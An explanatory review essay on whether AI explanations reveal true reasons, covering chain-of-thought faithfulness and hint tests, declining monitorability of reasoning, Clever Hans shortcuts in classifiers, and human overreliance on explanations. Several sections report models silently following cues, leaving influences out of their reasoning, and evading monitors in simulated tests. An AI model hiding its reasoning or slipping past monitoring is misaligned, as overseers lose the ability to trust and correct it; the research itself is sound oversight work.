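Models acknowledged the stolen answer most often, at 79.4%, and their own supposed earlier choice least often, at 35.5%, so they did not mainly leave out the improper influences. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's expectation that people report conspicuous causes best, since a stolen answer key is hard to overlook. The pattern also means an overseer could easily be falsely reassured by a model that reports dramatic influences and omits ordinary ones.

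### Influences that arrive with the documents

Real influences are rarely labelled as hints. A language model that assesses loans might find the branch manager's opinion in an email it opened to check the applicant's salary. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 models on cases closer to this. In one case, the model had to give a view on a county board's vote about resettling Afghan refugees. Some versions included a plain summary of whether the user was liberal or conservative, while others included raw material, such as the user's browsing history, from which the model had to infer this. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool, such as a program that fetches emails.

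Gema and colleagues set a stricter standard than a mention. The reasoning had to state an intention to tailor the answer to the user's preference. They then calculated how often an answer followed the preference silently:

silent following = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the intention)

Suppose half of all answers follow the preference. If the reasoning states the intention in 80% of those, then 10% of all answers follow the preference with the intention unstated. If the reasoning states it in only 20% of them, that share rises to 40%.

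All 15 models stated the intention less often when the preference came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, and less often when they had to infer it. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Every model also silently followed the preference more often when it came through a tool. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap in silent following between message and tool by at most 7 points.

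In some cases, the reasoning may not mention the cue because the cue had no effect. There were only two sides to choose from, and around half the answers matched the user's side, so some may have matched by coincidence. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by counting only questions on which the model took no firm stance without the cue. Part of the gap could also arise because models attend less to what comes through a tool. Even so, an overseer should probably put less trust in reasoning that mentions no cue when the model has read a large file than when it has read one short message.

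### What an omission leaves open

Reasoning that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, a distinction that *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* tests. One experiment replaces reasoning that didn't mention a hint with three dots and has the model answer again. If the answer changes, the reasoning had influenced it. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many of the settings, and in 60% in one. Reasoning that omits a hint can therefore still affect the answer, though even in the 60% setting, 40% of answers stayed the same without any reasoning.

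In another test, the models answered each question 128 times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Google's small Gemma model had a close to 0.9 chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. For two other models, the chance stayed below 0.5. Extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention when hints were hidden in data tags or visual marks. The paper takes the improvement for the professor hint as a sign that the single texts were incomplete rather than unfaithful.

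This reading is generous, because a model that mentioned the professor in just 13% of attempts would have about a 0.89 chance of doing so at least once in 16. An applicant who gets one decision and one text is still likely to see no mention of the professor. But the result is useful to an auditor, who can run the same case many times and look for reasons that appear only occasionally.

An unmentioned hint can also affect the answer through the written reasoning. The paper used causal mediation analysis to separate the part of a hint's effect that passes through the written reasoning from the part that reaches the answer directly, and found that some of the effect did pass through the reasoning. Suppose the branch manager's email makes a model start with the applicant's steady job and mention her debts only late and briefly. Everything it writes may be true, and each sentence may push the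 decision towards approval. The text would then accurately record the later steps but omit why the model took those steps and not others. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes how to look for this by restarting the model from different points in its reasoning and seeing where the final answers begin to shift. This would distinguish one badly flawed step from a slight bias that builds up over many sentences.

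### When the model needs to write

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that on hard enough tasks, the written reasoning has to be part of the computation. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which process each token through a fixed number of layers. Information can pass from lower layers to higher ones, including those of later tokens, but not back down. Once a calculation reaches the top layer, the model can continue it only by writing a token, which then becomes input to the bottom layer. A calculation that needs more sequential steps than the layers allow must therefore go through the text, much as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers.

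Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from propensity, where a model could manage without written steps but tends to write them anyway. They add that the usual tests of faithfulness don't separate the two. I think hint tests mostly measure propensity. A model can copy a professor's answer without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write about the hint. If it rarely acknowledges such hints, that doesn't show that its written reasoning for a difficult proof is equally incomplete.

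A loan decision based on five facts is an easy task in this sense, so the loan officer can't rely on the argument from necessity. The same is probably true of many decisions about people, where the difficulty is weighing a few facts fairly rather than doing a long calculation.

An auditor can tell which situation she is in by having the model answer without writing any reasoning. If it does just as well, the text wasn't necessary. She can also cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake and see whether the answer changes. Young reports that Lanham and colleagues ran such tests on Claude models and found that the answers depended on the text much more for some tasks than for others.

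The argument shows only that a model uses some of the information in the text it needs to write. Korbak and colleagues accept that other relevant reasoning may stay inside the network. A model working out whether an applicant can afford a mortgage over 25 years may need to write down every sum, and an overseer can check them all. But it could assume unusually high living costs because of her postcode and never write that down. Korbak and colleagues also say that a model could in principle use words with meanings of its own. They think this is unlikely by default, because models learn to use language from human text, but further training could move them away from human usage.

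Written reasoning has still been useful in practice. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read a model's reasoning detected misbehaviour better than monitors that saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was typically more informative. This is compatible with the hint tests because, as with the poorer of the auditor's two methods for detecting postcode, mentioning a factor can be good evidence that it influenced the model even when leaving it out is not good evidence that it didn't.

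### Harder problems without written steps

Models need written reasoning for fewer and fewer tasks. In March 2026, OpenAI still described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI examined how the stages of building a model affect how well it reasons without writing and how far it can control what it writes in its reasoning.

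They found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without writing. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and perplexity measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Ordinary work to improve a model therefore also reduces its need to write out its reasoning. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence of this link and asked every leading developer to publish its figures.

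Some architectural changes have the same effect. According to press reports that draganover cites, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which sends information through the same layers several times. Each extra pass lets the model carry out more steps in sequence before it has to write anything, which directly weakens the argument from necessity. Korbak and colleagues had warned about architectures that reason at length without text.

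Later training can increase the second quantity, a model's control over its reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues found this effect with both reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, and training on text that other models wrote. Neither quantity perfectly measures how informative the reasoning is, but based on both, the team expected reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models improve.

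The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, reached a similar conclusion in December. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested before. AISI also found that recent models evaded monitoring in simulated tests more often than earlier ones.

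The jump from 6 to 40 minutes changes how an overseer should read a written solution. Suppose a problem would take a strong student 20 minutes. With an earlier model, the overseer could be fairly sure the written steps were part of the work, because the model couldn't have found the answer without them. GPT-6 Astra might have found the answer first and written the steps afterwards, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it described carrying the 1. Valid steps still support the answer, but they are weaker evidence of how the model reached it. Nobody can see this change in the text, so an overseer who established that one model needed its written steps has to test the next model again.

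OpenAI has already seen some loss of information in its own tests. In documentation quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, the company reports that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), Winter argues that AI undermines accountability when people can't monitor it.

Developers may be able to slow or partly reverse the decline. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example because earlier training had compressed it, and monitoring improved for all three. In models whose reasoning had not deteriorated, the extra stage made the final answer depend more on the written reasoning. This is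 encouraging, but reasoning can be very informative about an answer without including what led to it.

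## Can an explanation show whether a system is right for the right reasons?

A horse called Hans became famous because he seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), careful examination showed that he relied on his questioners' subtle facial expressions. He couldn't answer if he couldn't see a face. Machine-learning researchers now use the name Clever Hans for a model that relies on a spurious feature, which is something in the input that correlates with the right answer in the training data but isn't relevant to it.

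Measuring accuracy often fails to expose such a model because engineers usually test it on cases set aside from the same collection it learned from. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that these cases often contain the same spurious features, so accuracy stays high until someone uses the model elsewhere. An explanation seems the obvious remedy because it is meant to show how the model got its answers, and in some well-known cases explanations have exposed a bad basis for those answers.

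### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large American project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, if you picked one patient who had died and one who had survived, the network gave the one who had died a higher risk 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression.

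The researchers also trained a program that learns if-then rules. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that the program learned a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The researchers found this odd even without medical training and asked the project's doctors, who thought the pattern in the records was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help sooner, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that relied on the rule might have sent patients with asthma home without that treatment.

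This explanation came from a readable model, not the neural network. The researchers reasoned that if the rule program had learned the pattern, the network must have too. It very likely had, but neither account describes a test of the network, such as entering the same patient with and without asthma. They rejected the network mainly because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this by changing one weight.

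Their caution was justified. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on 9,847 of the patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model adds up separate risk scores for each feature and for a few pairs of features, and doctors can view each score as a graph. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients also got earlier and more aggressive care, though they say this needs investigation. The 1990s program had learned no rule about chest pain, so someone who read all its rules and corrected the one about asthma could have wrongly concluded that asthma was the network's only such problem.

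### The tag on the horse pictures

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that combines statistics about small patches of the picture. They were almost equally good at finding horses, scoring 81.6% and 80.5% on the benchmark's usual measure.

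The researchers explained both models with layer-wise relevance propagation. This feature attribution method passes the output score backwards through the model, dividing it up at each step until every pixel has a share. Maps of these shares highlighted the horse and rider for the network. For some pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a tag giving the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. According to Lapuschkin and colleagues, people had used the collection for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

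The researchers edited the pictures to test whether the tag mattered. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's answer hardly changed. When they added a tag to a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier called it a horse.

Here the explanation did reveal something nobody had suspected. It helped that the researchers had a second model for comparison, and that anyone can see a tag has nothing to do with horses.

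However, the neural network also used a shortcut. It could process only square pictures, so the engineers had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at their edges. In aeroplane pictures this usually produced a plain blue border, which the network learned to use as a sign of an aeroplane. People had already inspected its maps for all 20 kinds of object and missed the shortcut. The researchers found it only after a program had sorted the maps into groups by similarity. When they changed the padding, the network's output changed substantially.

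### The markers on chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks to find out what they relied on. According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), the team was suspicious before looking at any explanations, because in the data other groups had used, all the positive images came from one source and all the negative images from another. A network could therefore get the right answers just by recognising the source. The team's version of this data had 408 positive images, taken from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from a single American hospital.

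The first evidence also came from an ordinary test, in which the networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Saliency maps then suggested a reason, because they sometimes highlighted the lungs but also highlighted the markers for the patient's left or right side, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. Radiologists don't routinely use any of these three to assess COVID-19.

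DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose about a millionfold for the negative one. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None had a larger effect on the positive image, and only four had a larger effect on the negative one.

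Testing in other hospitals wouldn't have been enough to catch every shortcut, because some also work there. For example, patients were positioned differently in positive and negative images in both of the team's datasets, so a network that used this difference would still have done fairly well in the outside test. The team concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcuts as a major reason a review one year into the pandemic found no clinically viable models of this kind.

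Even this investigation may have missed some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* examined COVIDx, an early public dataset of COVID-19 X-rays, using models that detect particular shortcuts, and found that positive and negative images also differed in sharpness and contrast. A saliency map probably would not reveal these differences, because it can only highlight parts of an image, and sharpness and contrast are properties of the whole image.

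### Looking for a feature that nobody suspects

The pneumonia researchers knew that asthma is bad for the lungs, and the X-ray team knew where its images came from. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help someone who doesn't already know what to look for. They imagined an engineer who receives a finished network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag.

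The researchers trained networks to estimate the age of hand bones from X-rays, grade arthritis in knees and recognise dog breeds. For each task, they added a signal (a small tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to every training picture in one class. They then added the same signal to new pictures that the network had placed in other classes. If this moved more than 85% of these pictures into the class with the signal, they counted the network as relying on it. They also trained clean networks, for which none of the signals moved more than 10% of pictures into any class.

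When Adebayo and colleagues knew what to look for, the methods could often find the tag and the stripes. They compared each feature attribution map with an ideal map that highlighted only the signal, using a similarity score that is nearly 0 for random pictures and 1 for identical ones. Average scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.88 for networks that relied on the tag, depending on the task and method, but only from 0.13 to 0.35 for the blurred background.

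The maps also sometimes indicated that the network relied on the tag when it didn't. The next table shows how closely the maps of tagged pictures matched the ideal map when the network relied on the tag and when it didn't.

| Method | Bone age, relies on tag | Bone age, clean | Dog breeds, relies on tag | Dog breeds, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
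| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For dog breeds, the maps highlighted the tag about as strongly when the network ignored it as when the network used it. With the plain gradient, the clean network's maps matched the tag slightly better. A highlighted tag in one of these maps was therefore almost no evidence that the network used it. This is why the X-ray team's swaps of random patches matter so much, and why Lapuschkin and colleagues had to edit the horse pictures.

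An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at pictures without one. Adebayo and colleagues found that clean and tag-reliant networks often produced quite different maps for such pictures, with similarity scores of about 0.3 to 0.4 for most methods. In principle that difference could warn the engineer, but she has no clean copy of her network for comparison, and a map with no tag in it can't show her that the tag is the problem.

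Two other kinds of explanation had the same limitation. TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept, such as a wrist bone or a hospital tag, but the user must choose the concept and supply example pictures of it. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and gave fewer false alarms than the maps. When they tested only medical concepts, the results for the clean and tag-reliant networks were too similar to tell apart. Influence functions rank the training pictures by their effect on a prediction. They could reveal the tag if the engineer picked a tagged picture to explain and noticed that the top-ranked training pictures also had tags.

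Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers warned some participants that the classifier might rely on spurious signals. These are the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | No warning, clean model | No warning, spurious model | Warning, clean model | Warning, spurious model |
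|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV tended to reject the spurious model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective without a warning. That is a little harsh, because SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the median rating of the spurious model from 4 to 3 among people without a warning. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and an overseer who feels neutral about a defective model probably won't stop its release.

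*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some post hoc explanations may be able to reveal unknown spurious features. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task. Even if a model that relies on spurious features produces measurably different explanations from one that doesn't, a person still has to notice the difference and understand what it means.

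Newer methods depend less on chance because they search many explanations automatically. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) tested such a method with five spurious sounds planted in training data. The classifiers had learned four of them as shortcuts. The method clearly identified three, but it reported the fourth, wind, as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms for models that hadn't learned a shortcut. This result is much better than that of Adebayo and colleagues, although it rests on only a few planted sounds. For images, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) describes an auditing method that maps where a model uses shortcuts, but it relies on sensitive attributes that the auditor already knows.

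With text, it may be easier to start from the training data than from explanations. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, studied language models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, the word "never" tends to appear in contradictions. This doesn't show that a model uses the word, so their method goes further:

1. A large language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes superficial patterns, each written as a short test that a computer can run.
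2. The program keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.
3. It checks whether the classifier favours that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
4. A language model rewrites sentences to remove the pattern while preserving the relationship between them, and the program measures whether the classifier becomes less likely to choose the label.

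The last step confirmed 9 of 10 patterns for the model BERT but only 6 for a similar model, RoBERTa. Unlike BERT, RoBERTa didn't use patterns linked to contradictions. In a separate task, judging whether reviews are positive, the method found patterns in the data but no evidence that the model used any of them. An auditor who looked only at the data would have wrongly concluded that these models used every pattern found there.

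BERT and RoBERTa only choose labels and do not write explanations. The hint tests used models that do, but these tests also started with influences that the researchers had planted. In the self-driving car dilemma, swapping the men and women exposed a role of sex that GPT-5.2's explanation had not revealed.

### Why a reassuring explanation shows less

Suppose an explanation of the bank's loan model names the applicant's postcode. If an auditor changes the postcode and the output changes too, she has shown that the model uses it, and no other explanation can disprove that. If the explanation names only payment history and debts, she has no comparable test to show that the model uses nothing improper, because that claim covers every applicant and every feature, including those she hasn't thought of.

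Alarming explanations are more useful because they suggest what to test next, but that doesn't make them more trustworthy. On the dog pictures, a highlighted tag was almost worthless as evidence until someone ran a further test.

Reassuring explanations are weak evidence partly because a shortcut may affect only some cases. About 20% of the horse pictures had a tag, so someone who looked at maps for ten random horse pictures would have about an 11% chance of seeing no tag. If only 1% had a tag, that chance would be 90%, and she would need to look at about 300 maps to have a 95% chance of seeing one. These figures also assume she would recognise the problem when she saw it, which people failed to do with the blue borders. Janizek, one of the X-ray researchers, likewise warns in the Allen School's account that a system may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays.

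A model can use proper and improper features together. A saliency map that highlights the lungs may correctly show what the network used for one X-ray, but the network may use the side marker for the next. It may also use the lungs improperly, for instance by responding to how sharp that part of the image is. If an explanation method often misses factors that a model uses, a factor's absence from the explanation is only weak evidence that the model didn't use it. People can also deliberately make an explanation look harmless.

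An auditor can still rule out particular features. Adebayo and colleagues did this for their clean networks by adding each signal and checking that the answers rarely changed. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found no sharpness or contrast shortcuts in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. These results are useful, but they cover only the features that someone thought to test.

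A doctor can see everything a readable model uses. The newer pneumonia model, for example, has 56 graphs, and she could look at every one. She would still have to decide whether the model's reasons were right, which Caruana argues depends on its purpose. An insurer who wants to predict deaths under existing care should count asthma as lowering risk, because in practice it does. A hospital deciding whom to admit should not, because it needs to know what would happen to patients with asthma without the special care they now receive. The asthma graph is the same in both cases. Caruana also warns that deleting asthma from the data doesn't solve the problem, and prefers to keep it and edit the finished model.

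### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

When an explanation mentions nothing improper, readers often infer, without noticing, that the model uses nothing improper. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) discusses how people draw conclusions that explanations don't support. It connects this with the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something in more detail than they do.

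Xuan and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts the risk of a heart attack. If a feature attribution gives cholesterol the highest score, a patient may think that lowering her cholesterol would be enough to change the prediction. But the score doesn't show this, because the effect of cholesterol may depend on other features. If she instead receives a counterfactual in which lower blood pressure and more exercise change the prediction, she may think that these features influence the prediction most, when they are only part of one small change that would be enough. Xuan and colleagues cite user studies in which lay people inferred the importance of features from counterfactuals in this way.

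A warning about what an explanation leaves out can help, but a list of everything it leaves out would be too long to read. Xuan and colleagues propose giving people a second explanation chosen to correct the most likely misunderstanding of the first, such as a feature attribution alongside a counterfactual. They haven't yet tested this with users. A second explanation wouldn't reveal a shortcut that neither explanation shows, and if the two are consistent, an overseer might become even more confident that there is no shortcut.

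An explanation can also be empty. The bank could tell an applicant that "our algorithm assessed your details against its criteria", which is true of every applicant and gives no reason for the decision. If this makes her trust the decision more, she trusts it because she received an explanation, not because she learned anything about the model.

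## Do explanations help people catch wrong outputs?

A loan officer rarely has time to study the bank's whole model. She has a few minutes to decide whether its recommendation to refuse one application is right. Companies often attach an explanation, hoping it will help people like her notice when the model is wrong. Researchers have tested this in many experiments, and the answer depends partly on what they measure.

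### Counting the mistakes that people catch

In a typical experiment, researchers pick cases with known answers and fix how often the AI is right, for instance by choosing six cases that it gets right and four that it gets wrong. They randomly assign people to see the AI's answers with or without explanations. They then measure how often people agree with the AI when it is right. They also measure error recovery, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people reject and replace with the right one. Accepting a wrong answer is called overreliance.

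An average over all the cases can hide overreliance. In this invented example, the bank's model is right about 80 of 100 applications.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs that officers accept (of 80) | 56 | 68 |
| Wrong outputs that officers correct (of 20) | 10 | 4 |
| Right decisions (of 100) | 66 | 72 |

Explanations raise the officers' score from 66 to 72, but the officers correct only 4 of the model's mistakes instead of 10. They accept the model's recommendations more readily, and would score 80 if they accepted all of them. Suppose the bank starts lending to a new kind of applicant, for whom the model is right only half the time. If the officers keep the same habits, they will make about 60 correct decisions in 100 without explanations and about 53 with them.

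Error recovery figures can mislead too. If a question has more than two possible answers, people may reject the AI's wrong answer and choose another wrong one. They would also have got some of the cases wrong without any AI. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers to judge whether tutors had praised students effectively. GPT-4 supplied labels that were right 80% of the time. When GPT-4 was wrong, the trained tutors made the same mistake in 51.6% of cases without seeing its label and in 66.0% when they saw it. So most of the mistakes that look like overreliance in the second figure are ones the tutors would have made anyway.

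When the label came with written reasoning, the tutors' figure rose again, to 75.0%. Across all participants, written reasoning made people accept more wrong labels and reject fewer right ones. These effects roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy didn't change significantly, and a researcher who measured only accuracy would have missed both. People also took longer with written reasoning, about 10 to 12 seconds per case instead of 6 or 7.

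Asking people how much they trust a system can't replace these measurements. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that someone can distrust a system and still have to rely on it, or trust it highly without judging its advice case by case. The paper identifies 22 peer-reviewed studies since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance from people's decisions and met its other criteria. The changes that researchers tested, which included explanations, improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no explicit effect in six.

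### The earlier experiments

*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) tested explanations with an AI about as accurate as the people it advised. This matters because when an AI is much more accurate than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more will raise their accuracy. People judged whether reviews were positive and answered logic questions from a law school admission test. They did better with the AI's help, but explanations didn't improve their results further. According to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein et al., 2026), the explanations made people accept the AI's advice whether it was correct or not.

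*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested what happens when a model is systematically wrong. In the study, 457 clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI advice they received came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to rate pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps over the chest X-ray, which gave clinicians a chance to see that the model was relying on the wrong part of the image.

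| Advice | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

All four figures are relative to the clinicians' accuracy without AI, which was 73.0%, so the last one combines the effect of the biased advice with any effect of the explanations. To find the effect of the explanations alone, we can compare the two groups that received biased advice. Accuracy fell about 2 points less in the group that saw explanations. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points of harm to 7.2 points of benefit, so the explanations may have helped a little or hurt a little. Even with explanations, most of the drop in accuracy caused by the biased advice remained.

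*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Explanations made no significant difference to these results. Mishra and colleagues cite another meta-analysis, in which AI advice improved people's performance but adding explanations to the predictions did not improve it further. However, an average effect near zero could mean that explanations help with some tasks and harm performance on others.

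### Visual puzzles and verbal arguments

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared two tasks. In one, people solved Raven matrices, puzzles where they choose the missing piece of a patterned grid of shapes from eight options. In the other, they answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

The experiment measured the effect of the AI's answer separately from the effect of its explanation. For each puzzle, 27 people chose an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Finally, they saw an explanation and could change their answer again. Some explanations were written by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Others were heat maps for a network called DCNet, made by covering parts of the puzzle and recording how the network's output changed.

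| Stage | Right answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the AI's answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After seeing its answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After seeing its explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

All of the gain in accuracy came from seeing the AI's answer. Adding the explanation left accuracy about the same but made people more confident. This increase was statistically significant but small, and some of it may have come from seeing the puzzle a third time, since everyone went through the stages in the same order. People also made less use of the AI than they could have. The screen showed that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, but people were right less than half the time after seeing its answers.

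A second experiment divided 100 people into five groups of 20. Each person attempted ten hard puzzles, and four of the groups had an AI that was right about six of the ten. The group without AI got 24.6% right. The four groups with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences between them.

The groups seemed to differ more in how often they caught the AI's mistakes than in overall accuracy. Each group with AI saw a total of 80 wrong answers. The group that saw written explanations corrected 13 (16.2%), while the group that saw the AI's probabilities for the eight options corrected 30 (37.5%). But the group with written explanations also agreed with right answers more often (84.2% vs. 75.8%), so the two groups' overall accuracy differed by only about 3.5 percentage points.

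This result is not strong evidence against explanations. The test for differences in recovery among the four groups gave p = .055, just above the usual threshold of .05, and each group had only 20 people. The groups also saw different AIs, since the written explanations came with Claude's answers and the probabilities with DCNet's. The researchers selected the ten puzzles separately for each group to get the same number of mistakes. Claude's mistakes may have been harder to notice, or may have come on harder puzzles.

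The LSAT experiment, with 80 people in four groups, was better controlled because ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers for every group. The AI was again right on about six in ten questions.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Agreement with right answers | Error recovery | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Its written explanations | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
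| Explanations from human experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Its probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Here the language model's explanations helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. People who saw these explanations were the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. They were more accurate than each of the other groups, and the differences were large and statistically significant. The result for recovery is a little less certain, because the paper reports exactly the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, and one of them is probably a copying error. Even with these explanations, people left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

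Cohen and colleagues originally gave the paper a more alarming title, *The Persuasion Paradox*, and concluded that AI support is better at getting people to accept correct outputs than at helping them catch errors. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports that they replaced that version on 18 August 2026 with one that no longer uses the word "persuasion". The 16.2% and 37.5% figures remain, but the text now says that the differences weren't significant, and the abstract concludes that no single kind of support works best everywhere. The new conclusion fits the evidence better than a general warning about explanations would, because the LSAT group that received them did best on every measure.

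### More agreement, right or wrong

In November 2026, Mishra and colleagues published a larger experiment, in which 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 gave three verdicts on each car, based on its photographs, its specifications, and both together. Everyone saw the combined verdict. Some also saw the two separate verdicts, some saw an explanation, and some saw the separate verdicts with an explanation for each. The combined verdict was right 75% of the time. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected a wrong verdict gave the right one.

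| What people saw | Agreement with right verdicts | Error recovery | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Plus separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Plus an explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Plus separate verdicts and explanations | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

As people received more information, their accuracy rose, but they corrected a smaller share of the AI's wrong verdicts. They became more accurate because they agreed more often with an AI that was usually right. Between the first row and the last, the share of right verdicts they agreed with rose by 9.6 percentage points, while the share of wrong verdicts they corrected fell by 8.4. The gain outweighed the loss because three-quarters of the verdicts were right. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, the fuller display would stop improving accuracy once the AI was right less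 than about 47% of the time. It could also do harm well above that level if accepting a wrong verdict is much worse than rejecting a right one.

Explanations on their own raised accuracy by about 3 points, which was barely statistically significant, and their effect on error recovery was too small to distinguish from chance. The separate verdicts more clearly lowered error recovery, from 41.9% to 35.8%, and the drop came from cars for which the two verdicts agreed. When people could see this agreement, they corrected only 25.0% of wrong verdicts, compared with 37.5% when they couldn't. The researchers had selected the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether the verdicts agreed or conflicted, so agreement was no reason to trust it more. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so they could share the same mistake.

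Seeing that the photographs and specifications conflicted barely helped people correct wrong verdicts. They corrected 46.7% of them when they could see the conflict and 46.2% when they couldn't.

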